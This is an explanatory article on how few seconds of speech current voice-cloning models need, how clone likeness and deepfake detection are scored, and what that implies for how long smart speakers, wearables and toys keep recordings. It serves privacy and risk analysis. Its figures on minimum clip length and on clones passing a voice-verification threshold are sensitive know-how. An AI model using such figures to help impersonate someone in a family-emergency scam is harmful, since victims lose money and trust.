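# How Little Recorded Speech a Voice Clone Needs, and What That Means for Voice AI Data Retention

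## What a voice clone is and where stored speech comes in

Voice cloning uses software to produce speech that sounds like a particular person, in words that person never spoke. Early systems needed a large set of recordings, prepared as a new database for each voice. Current systems can work from a few seconds of ordinary speech. People now have always-on microphones in their kitchens, pockets and children's toys, and the companies behind these devices can end up holding hours of a household's speech. Since a few seconds can be enough to copy a voice, this raises the question of what these devices may keep.

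The case for limiting stored speech depends on how much that speech adds to a risk that exists anyway. For some speakers it may add almost nothing, and a video on a public page is usually easier to get than a file on a company's server. The fact that a few seconds of speech can be enough for a clone does not settle whether to limit storage. A fraudster needs more than a recording, and cloning also has uses that few people would want to stop. These include film dubbing and, as the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency) points out, helping people who have lost the ability to speak.

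### Copying a voice

A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that imitates one particular real person. For example, a scammer might play a father a voice clone of his daughter asking for money, though she never said those words.

Researchers define the term differently. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, reserve it for systems that turn text into speech. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, also separate it from voice conversion, in which one person speaks a sentence and software swaps in another person's voice. The difference hardly matters to Dana's father on the telephone, because both methods can produce the same call.

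*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes a cloning system as taking a text, which supplies the words, and a piece of speech, which supplies the voice. That piece of speech is the *reference clip*, a recording of the target speaker. It could be, for example, eight seconds from a birthday video that Dana posted.

*Zero-shot cloning* means copying a voice from a reference clip without training the model further on that speaker. A model that has never processed Dana's voice can take the eight seconds of her speech and a typed sentence and produce that sentence in her voice. *Fine-tuning* means training a speech model further on recordings of one speaker, which changes the model. For example, an audiobook publisher might fine-tune a model on three hours of one narrator's recordings.

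Fine-tuning and zero-shot cloning call for very different amounts of speech. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) used both methods on the same speakers, with one to three hours of each person's speech for fine-tuning and a single clip with its transcript for zero-shot cloning. A birthday video is enough for the zero-shot method, while fine-tuning on that scale takes an archive of recordings, which a device accumulates if nobody deletes them. Papers use the labels inconsistently, though. Azzuni and El Saddik cap "few-shot" cloning at five minutes of audio, whereas the famous-figures paper applies the same term to its hours of fine-tuning data. It is safer to check how much audio a system used, and whether anyone trained it further, than to rely on the label.

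*Timbre* is the sound quality that makes a voice recognisable whatever it says. Dana's father knows her by it from a single "hello". *Prosody* is a speaker's rhythm, pauses, stress and melody, such as Dana's habit of rushing into a sentence and stalling before the last word. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) attribute timbre mainly to the shape and size of the vocal tract, and count rhythm among the learned habits. A single "hello" contains timbre but very little of the speaker's learned habits, so a short clip and a long one may not reveal the same things about a person.

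To compare voices, software turns speech into a *speaker embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. Dana's "hello" might become a few hundred numbers, closer to her sister's than to a stranger's. A *voiceprint* is a speaker embedding, or a similar template, stored to recognise a person. A smart speaker that keeps Dana's embedding so that it reads out her calendar and not her husband's is keeping her voiceprint.

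### Measuring likeness

The usual automatic score for how closely a clone resembles its target is *speaker similarity*, or SIM. It is the cosine between the speaker embeddings of two recordings:

$$\text{SIM}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an embedding model turns a genuine recording of Dana into (3, 4) and a clone of her into (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has length 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives a speaker similarity of 0.96. If a colleague's recording becomes (5, 0), it scores 15 / 25 = 0.6 against Dana's genuine recording. The cosine can range from −1 to 1 and depends only on the proportions between the numbers, so (6, 8) scores exactly 1 against (3, 4).

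Whether 0.96 is a good score depends on how closely two genuine recordings of Dana match each other. If a second recording of her comes out at (5, 12), it scores 63 / 65, or about 0.97, against the first, so the clone is nearly as close to the first recording as the second one is. Carbonneau and colleagues insist on this comparison because the range of raw scores differs between embedding models. Another model might give the two genuine recordings 0.70, and a clone that scored 0.68 there could be just as good a copy as the one at 0.96. Scores from different embedding models therefore cannot be compared. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) repeats its whole evaluation with four models and warns readers against comparing scores across them. The score also has several names: SIM in *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot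 Text-to-speech* (2025), SECS in Azzuni and El Saddik's survey, and SPK in *FC-TTS* (2026).

Speaker similarity scores can miss features of a voice that a relative would notice. Engineers train most embedding models to tell speakers apart, and a model can do that using only the few features that separate people best. A high score is therefore evidence that a clone has the right sort of voice, but weaker evidence that Dana's father would take it for his daughter.

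### Measuring detection

A detector is software that scores how likely a clip is to be synthetic. Someone then has to choose the score above which the detector calls a clip fake. Raising that threshold lowers the *false alarm rate*, the share of real recordings that the detector calls fake, but raises the *miss rate*, the share of fakes that it lets through.

Take a detector that scores 100 real and 100 fake clips from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more suspicion:

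| Threshold | Real clips it flags, of 100 | Fakes it misses, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 24 | 4 |
| 20 | 45 | 1 |

At a threshold of 60, both error rates are 10%, and this shared value is the *equal error rate* (EER). With a finite set of clips, the rates may never match exactly. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to average the two rates at the threshold where they are closest. If this detector came closest at 9 false alarms and 11 misses, its EER would still be 10%. A detector that guessed by flipping a coin would flag about 50 of the real clips and miss about 50 of the fakes, for an EER of about 50%.

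The equal error rate makes detectors easy to rank, but few people would run one at that threshold. A bank that could tolerate missing only one fake in a hundred would have to set this detector's threshold to 20, which would flag 45 of every 100 genuine customers. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports the false alarm rate at a 1% miss rate alongside the equal error rate. The even split of real and fake clips is also artificial. On a day with 10,000 genuine calls and 10 cloned ones, a threshold of 60 would catch 9 clones and produce about 1,000 false alarms.

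Two usages in the literature can confuse readers. *Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023) uses "false alarm" for the opposite error, a fake that passes as genuine. Researchers who build cloning systems also publish equal error rates, but theirs measure a speaker-recognition program's errors in separating their clones from real recordings of the same person. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that a rate of 50% in that setting means the program cannot tell the clone from the person, which is what the builders hope for.

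### From a recording to a loss

The crime that makes most people worry about cloned voices is a family emergency call. Con artists have long telephoned people in the guise of a police officer or some other authority and asked for money to get a relative out of trouble. According to MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023), US regulators warned in March of that year that the relative's own voice might now be on the line. The FTC alert describes a grandson who says he has wrecked the car and landed in jail. For such a call to end in a loss, six things have to happen:

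1. Someone obtains a recording of the grandson.
2. A model copies his voice from it.
3. The scammer calls a relative.
4. The relative believes the voice and the story.
5. No software warns the relative.
6. The relative sends money.

Hutiri and colleagues borrow a term for this kind of sequence from environmental risk assessment, a "pathway" to harm, and they use it because a list of bad outcomes does not explain how any of them comes about. Since every link has to hold, the chance of a loss is a product:

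$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{recording}) \times P(\text{copy}) \times P(\text{call}) \times P(\text{belief}) \times P(\text{no warning}) \times P(\text{payment})$$

Each factor is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have occurred. Speech that a device has stored affects only the factor for obtaining a recording. Halving that factor halves the whole product, but the size of the reduction depends on the other five. If relatives nearly always recognized clones, or if phone software reliably detected them, strict deletion rules would prevent few losses and would need another justification. Scams that end in a payment are hard to count because incident databases include only what people report.

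Deleting a device's recordings does not bring the first factor to zero either. The FTC says a scammer could get a clip from content posted online, which no smart speaker company controls. The effect of deletion therefore varies greatly from person to person. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) treat exposure as one of the main influences on a person's risk, and note that voice actors, politicians and influencers often have recordings all over the internet. A smart speaker's archive adds little to the hundreds of hours a podcaster has already published. But if a seven-year-old's parents post no videos, a talking toy may hold the only recordings of the child outside the family's phones.

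### What a device can store

A *listening device* is an assistant, wearable or toy whose microphone stays on so that it can respond to speech. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes the usual sequence in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). On standby, the device holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer and checks them for its wake-up phrase, without sending any audio elsewhere. When it finds a match, it opens a channel and transmits what follows, often to a remote server. Because the check compares a probability with a threshold, it makes the same two kinds of error as a clone detector. A *false activation* occurs when a device starts recording although nobody addressed it, for instance because a television character said something close to the wake-up phrase.

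Suppose Dana says "set a timer for ten minutes" while her son talks in the background. The company can keep the *raw audio*, which is the sound recording itself. It contains Dana's words, timbre and prosody, along with her son's voice, and it can serve as a reference clip as is. The company can keep a transcript, which is just the text "set a timer for ten minutes". Nobody can clone a voice from text, although transcripts of longer conversations could give a scammer names and plans that make a story convincing.

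A company can instead keep a voiceprint. Nobody can play it back as speech, but it is riskier to keep than a transcript because it may help someone clone the voice. Sun and colleagues describe a family of cloning systems that steer a speech generator with embeddings from speaker-recognition models, the same kind of data a device stores to recognise its owner. Whether a particular voiceprint would work depends on whether somebody has a generator that accepts that type of embedding, so it is a less convenient starting point than a recording. Still, a company that deletes audio but keeps voiceprints has kept some information about the voice. In *Comments to the EDPB Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants*, speech-privacy researchers at ISCA SIG-SPSC add a caution about the word "template". Recognition systems model the range of features a speaker typically shows, so a match is a probability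 and never a certainty.

Laws classify these records differently. The EDPB regards voice data as inherently biometric and says the EU's stricter rules for sensitive data apply once a company uses it to identify someone. In the United States, according to Sharma and colleagues, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act counts voiceprints as biometric data, while a proposed federal privacy act leaves out audio.

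Two limits govern what a company holds. *Data minimization* means collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose needs. *Data Minimization*, by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, defines the standard as what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the service a person asked for. To set Dana's timer, the device needs the number ten and the word "minutes", and once it has understood them it no longer needs the recording. The *retention period* is the time between recording and deletion of all copies. If a company removes Dana's clip from her app after 30 days but leaves a copy with the staff who check transcripts for a year, the retention period is a year.

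The EDPB ties each retention period to a purpose. It rejects indefinite storage even where users can delete their data themselves, because the company is still responsible for setting a limit. By default, the company should delete the personal data once the device has answered the request, unless it has a valid legal basis to keep them for a specific purpose.

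## How a model copies a voice from a short recording

In 2017, Dana's two-second timer request would have been almost useless for cloning her voice. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a speech model for one person needed about 20 hours of that person's recordings. A model trained on 108 people's voices still needed about 20 minutes from each of them.

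The requirement then fell to seconds within about a year. In February 2018, Arık's team at the Chinese company Baidu cloned voices from as little as one short clip. In June, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that worked from about five seconds of speech. Microsoft's VALL-E, introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used three seconds of speech. Qwen3-TTS, a current system from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses three seconds, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

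| Year | System | Speech from the target | Speech from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One model per voice | about 20 hours | none |
| 2017 | One model for 108 voices | about 20 minutes | about 20 minutes from each of the other 107 |
| 2018 | Baidu (Arık and colleagues) | one or more short clips | 820 hours, 2,484 speakers |
| 2018 | Google (Jia and colleagues) | about 5 seconds | 436 hours with transcripts, plus 36 million short clips from 18,000 speakers |
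| 2023 | VALL-E (Wang and colleagues) | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours, about 7,000 speakers |
| 2026 | Qwen3-TTS (Hu and colleagues) | 3 seconds | over 5 million hours |

Engineers need less speech from the target because they train the model on recordings of other people. Five million hours of these recordings is about 570 years of continuous speech.

The length of recording needed has hardly changed since 2018, but clones now sound much more like the speaker. Google and Microsoft both asked listeners to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a clone of an audiobook reader sounded like the real person. Google's 2018 clones averaged 3.03, compared with 4.33 for two genuine recordings of the same reader. Clones from Microsoft's VALL-E averaged 4.38, compared with 4.5 for genuine recordings. The gap shrank from 1.3 points to about 0.1, though the comparison is rough because the listeners were different. The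 title of Microsoft's 2024 paper on the next version, *VALL-E 2*, includes the words "Human Parity".

### Why other people's speech helps

Suppose Dana's eight-second birthday clip does not contain the sound in the middle of "measure". A model trained only on that clip would have no example of the sound. If the model was first trained on recordings of thousands of people, it has learned from many voices like hers how that sound varies with the rest of a voice, so it can estimate how Dana would say it. The clip only has to show where Dana's voice lies among the voices the model can already produce, which takes far less information than describing a voice from scratch.

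The model can produce voices that lie between the ones it trained on, rather than just picking the nearest. Jia and colleagues gave their generator random speaker embeddings instead of a clip and got natural-sounding speech in voices that belonged to nobody in the training data. Arık and colleagues took a British man's embedding, added the average woman's embedding minus the average man's, and got a British woman's voice.

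If this account is right, training on more speakers should improve likeness, and it does. Listeners rated clones 2.23 for similarity when Google's team trained the part of the system that recognises voices on 1,200 speakers, and 3.03 when the team used 18,000. But the larger dataset also had more recordings and was used with a bigger network. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, isolated the effect of speaker count by keeping the number of recordings fixed and varying only how many people they came from. Intelligibility stopped improving much beyond about 50 speakers, whereas speaker similarity kept rising until about 500, so a model needs many more people to learn the range of human voices than to learn to pronounce English.

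The method works less well for people whose voices are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even 60,000 hours of training speech do not cover every voice, particularly those of speakers with accents. On a test set with varied accents, VALL-E's similarity rating fell to 3.81, compared with 4.29 for real recordings. Adults narrate most audiobooks, which suggests that a model trained on them would also do worse on a seven-year-old's voice, though Wang's team did not test children.

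### Where the voice enters the calculation

A sentence can be spoken in many ways, even by one person. Cloning systems therefore learn a probability distribution over possible recordings and draw one from it:

$$S \sim p(S \mid x, r; \theta)$$

Here $S$ is the new speech, $r$ is the reference clip, and $x$ is the text, usually as a sequence of phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set in training. The vertical bar means "given", and $\sim$ means the system draws one outcome at random. The same sentence and clip can therefore produce different readings. When Wang's team had VALL-E say "I must do something about it" twice, one version stressed "must" and the other did not.

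Cloning methods differ in where they put Dana's voice in this formula. A speaker encoder replaces $r$ with a short list of numbers. Continuation keeps $r$ as a sequence of audio codes, and fine-tuning changes $\theta$.

### Turning the clip into an embedding

Google's 2018 system shows the speaker-encoder method in its simplest form. It takes a sentence to speak and a few seconds of the target's speech, with no transcript. The encoder cuts the clip into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds and turns each window into a list of 256 numbers. It then averages these lists and scales the result to unit length to produce an embedding. A second network takes the embedding and the sentence's phonemes and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. A third network turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

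Google trained the encoder only to tell speakers apart, not to generate speech. Noisy recordings without transcripts are good enough for telling speakers apart, so the team could use speech from 18,000 people.

MiniMax-Speech, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in 2025, trains the encoder and the generator together, so that the embedding carries what the generator needs. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *MiniMax-Speech* that the clip used during training must not be the same recording that the model is learning to produce, because the embedding can then carry the words as well as the voice. In use, the generator takes the text and the embedding and produces 25 audio tokens per second of speech. Each token is a code number that stands for a short slice of sound, and a second model turns the tokens into detailed sound. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) also trains its encoder together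 with the generator and works from clips without transcripts.

Many systems still use an embedding from an ordinary speaker-recognition model. CosyVoice2, a widely used open system, gets its audio tokens from a model trained to recognise words, so these tokens may contain little of the speaker's timbre. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) gives this as the reason CosyVoice2 passes a speaker embedding to its second stage.

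MiniMax's researchers trained one version of their system with their own encoder and another with embeddings from an existing speaker-recognition model. The recognition embeddings gave a speaker similarity of 0.746, slightly above the 0.730 from the company's own encoder, although the speech was a little less clear. A voiceprint stored on a device can therefore be used to make a good clone if a generator accepts its type. The similarity score also comes from a speaker-recognition model, so it may somewhat favour the recognition embeddings.

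### Continuing the clip

VALL-E treats cloning as a language model treats text: given the beginning of a sequence, it predicts what comes next. For this to work, the sound has to become a sequence of symbols. VALL-E uses a neural codec, compression software that turns audio into code numbers and back. The steps are:

1. The codec turns the three-second clip into 75 frames per second with eight codes in each, 1,800 codes in all. Each code is one of 1,024 possible values.
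2. The system joins the transcript of the clip to the new sentence and converts both to phonemes.
3. A language model receives the phonemes and the first code of every frame in the clip. It predicts the first code of the next frame, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the new sentence ends.
4. A second model fills in the other seven codes of each new frame, which carry finer acoustic detail.
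5. The codec turns the new codes into sound.

For the third step, the general formula becomes a product over frames:

$$p(c \mid x, \tilde{c}; \theta) = \prod_{t} p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, \tilde{c}, x; \theta)$$

As before, $x$ is the phonemes and $\theta$ is the parameters. The new code $c_t$ for frame $t$ depends on $x$, the codes $\tilde{c}$ of the reference clip, and all the new codes before it, $c_{<t}$.

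The continuation comes out in Dana's voice because the model was trained on audiobook recordings, which almost always have the same reader throughout. The best prediction of the next code is therefore one that fits the voice so far. Wang and colleagues did not mark any part of a training recording as the clip, since any beginning can serve as the prompt for the rest. When they withheld the clip from the language model in the third step but still gave it to the second model, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754.

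VALL-E also copies whatever else is in the clip, such as an echo or an angry tone. Newer systems can copy the voice without the sound of the room. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce clean speech from clips with background noise, phone-quality sound, a distant microphone or a hand over the microphone. This training covers recordings such as a request shouted across a kitchen at a smart speaker.

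### Comparing the two methods in one system

MiniMax-Speech can use the embedding alone or combine it with a transcribed clip that the model continues. The company calls these methods "zero-shot" and "one-shot", but both are zero-shot cloning in the usual sense because neither involves further training. The researchers tested both on about 2,000 Chinese and 1,000 English samples. The word error rate is the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong when it transcribes the output.

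| | Similarity, Chinese | Similarity, English | Word errors, Chinese | Word errors, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.750 | 0.730 | 1.25% | 2.14% |
| Embedding only | 0.783 | 0.692 | 0.83% | 1.65% |
| Embedding plus transcribed clip | 0.799 | 0.738 | 0.99% | 1.90% |

Adding the transcribed clip raised similarity by 0.046 in English and 0.016 in Chinese, but made the speech slightly less clear. Listeners also found the embedding-only speech more natural. Zhang and colleagues explain that the embedding lets the model choose a rhythm that suits the new sentence, while a transcribed clip pulls it towards the rhythm of the recording. Hu and colleagues offer the same choice in Qwen3-TTS. They recommend the embedding for real-time use and say that the transcribed clip "better preserves prosody".

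Three of the four clone scores are higher than the score for real recordings. A clone can score higher because it copies one particular clip, probably including something of its microphone and mood, while a second real recording comes from another moment. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the clones sound more like Dana than Dana does. Once systems reach this level, the similarity score is of little use for judging how good they are.

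### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning on a speaker's transcribed recordings produces a new set of model parameters $\theta$ specific to that speaker. Arık and colleagues compared adjusting all 25 million parameters of their model with adjusting only a 128-number speaker embedding. With one clip, adjusting all the parameters did slightly worse on likeness, because there was too little speech to fit so many parameters. With more than five clips, it beat every other method they tried.

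Fine-tuning still produces a closer copy in some recent comparisons. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026), fine-tuning on a single speaker gave a similarity of 0.554 for three audiobook readers, against 0.425 and 0.454 for models trained without those readers. MiniMax offers a lighter form of fine-tuning that keeps the model fixed and optimises only the speaker's embedding. The company reports that this helps most with strong accents or distinctive voices.

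The advantage of fine-tuning is shrinking because newer models can take in much longer clips. *Mega-TTS 2* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that its model did better with long clips than a fine-tuned model when both had between ten seconds and five minutes of a person's speech. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 speakers, fine-tuning a separate copy of Qwen3-TTS for each on an average of 1.7 hours of speech. The paper's own model received ten minutes of each person's speech and no further training, and it scored better on six of eight measures of prosody in both Chinese and English. An archive of someone's speech used to be useful mainly to people who could train a model on it, but a model can now use several minutes of it directly.

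### Why timbre needs less speech than prosody

Dana's timbre depends mainly on her vocal tract, which does not change from one sentence to the next, so almost any second of her speech helps the model copy it. Her prosody varies with what she is saying, to whom, and in what mood. A short clip shows how she spoke on only one occasion, which is not enough to separate her usual prosody from what was particular to that moment. If she was laughing in the birthday video, for example, the clone may sound amused even when it is used for a serious request, such as asking for bail money.

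A simple averaging argument shows how large the difference can be. If $n$ independent stretches of speech each give an estimate with a typical error of $\sigma$, the error of their average is

$$\text{error}(n) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that each second of speech gives an estimate of Dana's timbre with an error of 10, on a scale where two strangers differ by 100. Four seconds bring the error down to 5. Her habit of pausing before the last word of a sentence takes longer to estimate. Each sentence gives only one estimate, and because the pause varies so much from sentence to sentence, suppose the error is 60. Getting that down to 5 takes $(60/5)^2 = 144$ sentences, or about 14 minutes at six seconds each.

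Chen and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave one model between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of each person's speech and changed nothing else. Speaker similarity stayed about the same, while measures of speaking rate, emphasis and intonation improved with longer clips, mostly up to about ten minutes. The plateau after that may come from the model rather than the speakers, because the model compresses a clip of any length into 32 vectors. Jia and colleagues attributed a plateau in their own results, at around five seconds, to the small size of their embedding.

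The averaging argument depends on the stretches being independent, and stretches from one recording often are not. If Dana has a cold, it affects every second of that recording. Jiang and colleagues point out that a person's timbre also changes with their manner of speaking, which is why their system draws on several recordings. Ten short recordings from different days should therefore reveal more about a voice than a single recording of the same total length.

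A longer recording also offers more clips to choose from. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, analysed hundreds of thousands of outputs from four models and found that the choice of clip substantially changed the clone's likeness, naturalness and clarity. Software that picked the clip reduced word errors by a third to two fifths compared with a random choice.

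A smart speaker that keeps three seconds per request would hold ten minutes of Dana's speech after 200 requests, or 20 days at ten requests a day. That is plenty for her timbre but a poor sample of her prosody, because people ask for timers in much the same way every time. Chen's team found that a person's prosody in one sentence is usually closer to their prosody in similarly worded sentences than in random ones. So 200 timer requests would give a model little evidence of how Dana sounds when she is frightened and talking to her father. A wearable that records her conversations would capture much more of that.

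## How many seconds of speech a convincing clone needs

Current software can make a recognisable copy of an adult's voice from about three or four seconds of clear speech. A ten-second clip gives a closer copy, and each second beyond that adds little to the sound of the voice. Clips shorter than two seconds give much worse copies. Copying a person's manner of speaking takes around ten minutes of speech.

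"Recognisable" here means that software or strangers rate the clone as similar to the target, which is a lower bar than convincing Dana's father.

### How similar two real recordings are

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of real audiobook recordings, using 100 pairs of clips from the same reader and 100 pairs from different readers. Same-reader pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. Different-reader pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. A clone that scored 0.57 would match its target more closely than a quarter of the same-reader pairs matched each other.

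The same researchers also cloned audiobook readers with their own copy of a system that Meta introduced in *Voicebox* (2023). The clones' similarity score averaged 0.649, almost the same as for two genuine recordings. The method slightly inflates the clones' score, because the software compared each clone with the clip it was made from.

The yardstick only works for the embedding model that Kim and colleagues used. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, scored one set of clones with three embedding models and got 0.766, 0.866 and 0.944. The choice of model also changed which cloning system scored higher. With one, IndexTTS2 scored 0.695 and XTTS-v2 scored 0.575, while with another, IndexTTS2 scored 0.885 and XTTS-v2 scored 0.923. The 0.944 and the 0.66 for genuine pairs both come from embeddings built on a speech model called WavLM,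 but that is not enough to make the two scores comparable.

### What happens as the clip gets longer

To measure the effect of clip length, researchers vary how much of a person's speech a model gets and keep everything else the same. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid online raters to judge how much clones of 20 speakers resembled the real people. Other teams relied on similarity scores. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that anyone can download. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested a Turkish system on four speakers, with three texts per speaker and three attempts at each text. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut clips of different lengths from the start of one recording for each of 30 people. In *Zero-Shot TTS with Enhanced Audio Prompts*, Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2026) used spontaneous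 speech recorded outside the studio and compared each speaker's longest available clip with the shortest.

Scores in this table are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Test | Result by clip length | Gains level off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One model, ratings from 1 to 5 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 | about 6 s |
| Mikheev and colleagues | One model, similarity score | Rises from about 1 s; much lower below 2 s | about 4 s |
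| Jin and colleagues | 18 models, similarity score | Rises fastest with short clips | about 8 to 12 s |
| Saygili and colleagues | One model, similarity score | 5 s: 0.56; 20 to 30 s: 0.64 to 0.67 | 20 to 30 s |
| Ma and colleagues | One model, similarity score | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 | still rising at 24 s |
| Giraldo and colleagues | Two models, similarity score | 5.5 s on average: 0.24 and 0.14; 7.7 s: 0.35 and 0.19 | no longer clips in the test |
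| Chen and colleagues | One model, 37 speakers, similarity score | 30 s to 30 min: about the same | before 30 s |

The experiment by Ma and colleagues gives the clearest picture of how the gains shrink. Going from 3 to 6 seconds raised similarity by 0.070. Going from 6 to 12 seconds raised it by another 0.070, and going from 12 to 24 by 0.051. A simple formula fits these numbers fairly well:

$$\text{SIM}(t) \approx 0.378 + 0.07 \log_2(t/3)$$

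Here $t$ is the clip length in seconds. At 24 seconds the formula gives 0.588, a little above the measured 0.569. Each doubling of the clip length brings a similar gain but takes twice as much additional speech as the previous doubling. One more second adds about 0.023 between 3 and 6 seconds, and about 0.004 between 12 and 24 seconds.

The real effect of clip length is probably larger, because the model also received an ordinary speaker embedding that the researchers always computed from the full 24-second clip. The three-second clones therefore used some information from 24 seconds of speech, and would probably have scored below 0.378 without it.

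Human raters noticed less difference. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, going from two to eight seconds raised the rating by only 0.16 on a five-point scale, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.1. The same model with six-second clips scored 4.02 in this test and 4.09 in another comparison in the paper, so gaps of that size may be due to chance.

### Why the studies disagree about where gains stop

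The point where gains level off depends partly on the software. Mikheev and colleagues trained their model with clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds, which may be why similarity stopped rising at four. Jiang and colleagues found that VALL-E improved between 3 and 10 seconds and then got much worse at 20, which they attribute to training on single-sentence clips. The Turkish system broke down with long clips. Speech-recognition software transcribing its output got 47% of the characters wrong at 60 seconds and 90% wrong at 120 seconds.

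Better models get more out of long clips. *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) compares clips of 3, 8 and 15 seconds. Two older systems, StyleTTS2 and HierSpeech++, gained nothing in similarity between 8 and 15 seconds, while the paper's own model benefited from longer clips. Jin and colleagues saw the same split among their 18 models, where stronger ones such as CosyVoice 2 kept improving with longer clips and StyleTTS2 improved very little. If this pattern continues, a stored minute of speech will help a future model more than it helps most current ones.

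Results also depend on which recording a clone is compared with. Saygili et al. and Ma et al. compared each clone with a different recording of the same person, and in both studies clones made from clips of 20 seconds or more did best. This test is harder than comparing a clone with the clip it copied, and closer to what Dana's father does when he compares a voice on the phone with the many conversations he remembers.

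The Turkish study gives a rough sense of how good a five-second clone is. PatientDesk AI, the company behind the system, checks a user's identity before it fine-tunes a model on their voice. The user reads a random sentence aloud, and software compares it with the recordings they uploaded. In a test with 13 people, a similarity threshold of 0.45 rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs. Clones made from five seconds of speech averaged 0.56, so if the check uses the same embeddings as the cloning tests, the average clone would pass. To guard against this, the company refuses to synthesise any sentence currently used in a check.

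### The lower limit

The evidence on very short clips is thin. Mikheev and colleagues saw the score from one embedding model drop sharply for clips under two seconds. They suspect the speaker encoder caused the drop, not the model that generates the speech. They trained with few or no clips shorter than 1.2 seconds, so another system might do better. *Voicebox* reports the same similarity as VALL-E with about two thirds as much audio, which would mean two seconds instead of three.

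Dana's two-second timer request is therefore close to the minimum, and a single "stop" is probably too short. In *The ISCSLP 2024 Conversational Voice Clone (CoVoC) Challenge* (2024), a contest between cloning systems, similarity to the speaker rose most noticeably between clips of up to 5 seconds and clips of 5 to 10 seconds. A few stored requests would add up to that length.

### Seconds for the sound of a voice, minutes for its manner

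A few seconds of speech are enough to copy a voice's timbre, and most of the improvement comes within about ten seconds. Copying its prosody takes minutes of speech, and in the best current evidence prosody keeps improving up to about ten minutes.

That evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested clips of 30 seconds to 30 minutes, with each shorter clip taken from the beginning of a longer one. Similarity stayed flat partly because the system took timbre from a separate speaker encoder and used the long clip only for prosody.

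Listeners also rated how closely the prosody of each output matched a real recording of the same sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-TTS with a ten-second clip scored 2.94 in Chinese and 3.13 in English. The team's own model, which builds on Qwen3-TTS, scored 3.53 in both languages with ten minutes of speech. An earlier version with the same ten minutes but without the last stage of training scored only 3.24 in Chinese and 3.20 in English, so most of the benefit depended on training the model to use the extra speech. Only three listeners rated each output, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

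*Improving Language Model-Based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2023) describes a model that takes timbre from one clip and speaking style from another. With the timbre clip fixed at three seconds, the output came closer to real recordings of the speaker as the style material grew from one sentence to 20.

The kind of speech matters as well as the amount. In *The ISCSLP 2024 Conversational Voice Clone (CoVoC) Challenge*, listeners judged clones more spontaneous when the reference clip was from a conversation than when it was read aloud. Some systems did much worse with the read clips.

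Voice clones are still weak at conveying emotion. Jin and colleagues had their 18 models speak scripts from real scam robocalls, and an AI judge scored how well the emotion in the voice fit the text. The models scored worse on these scripts than on ordinary sentences, although scam scripts usually express fear or urgency more openly. A clone can match Dana's timbre and still sound too calm for someone who has just crashed a car.

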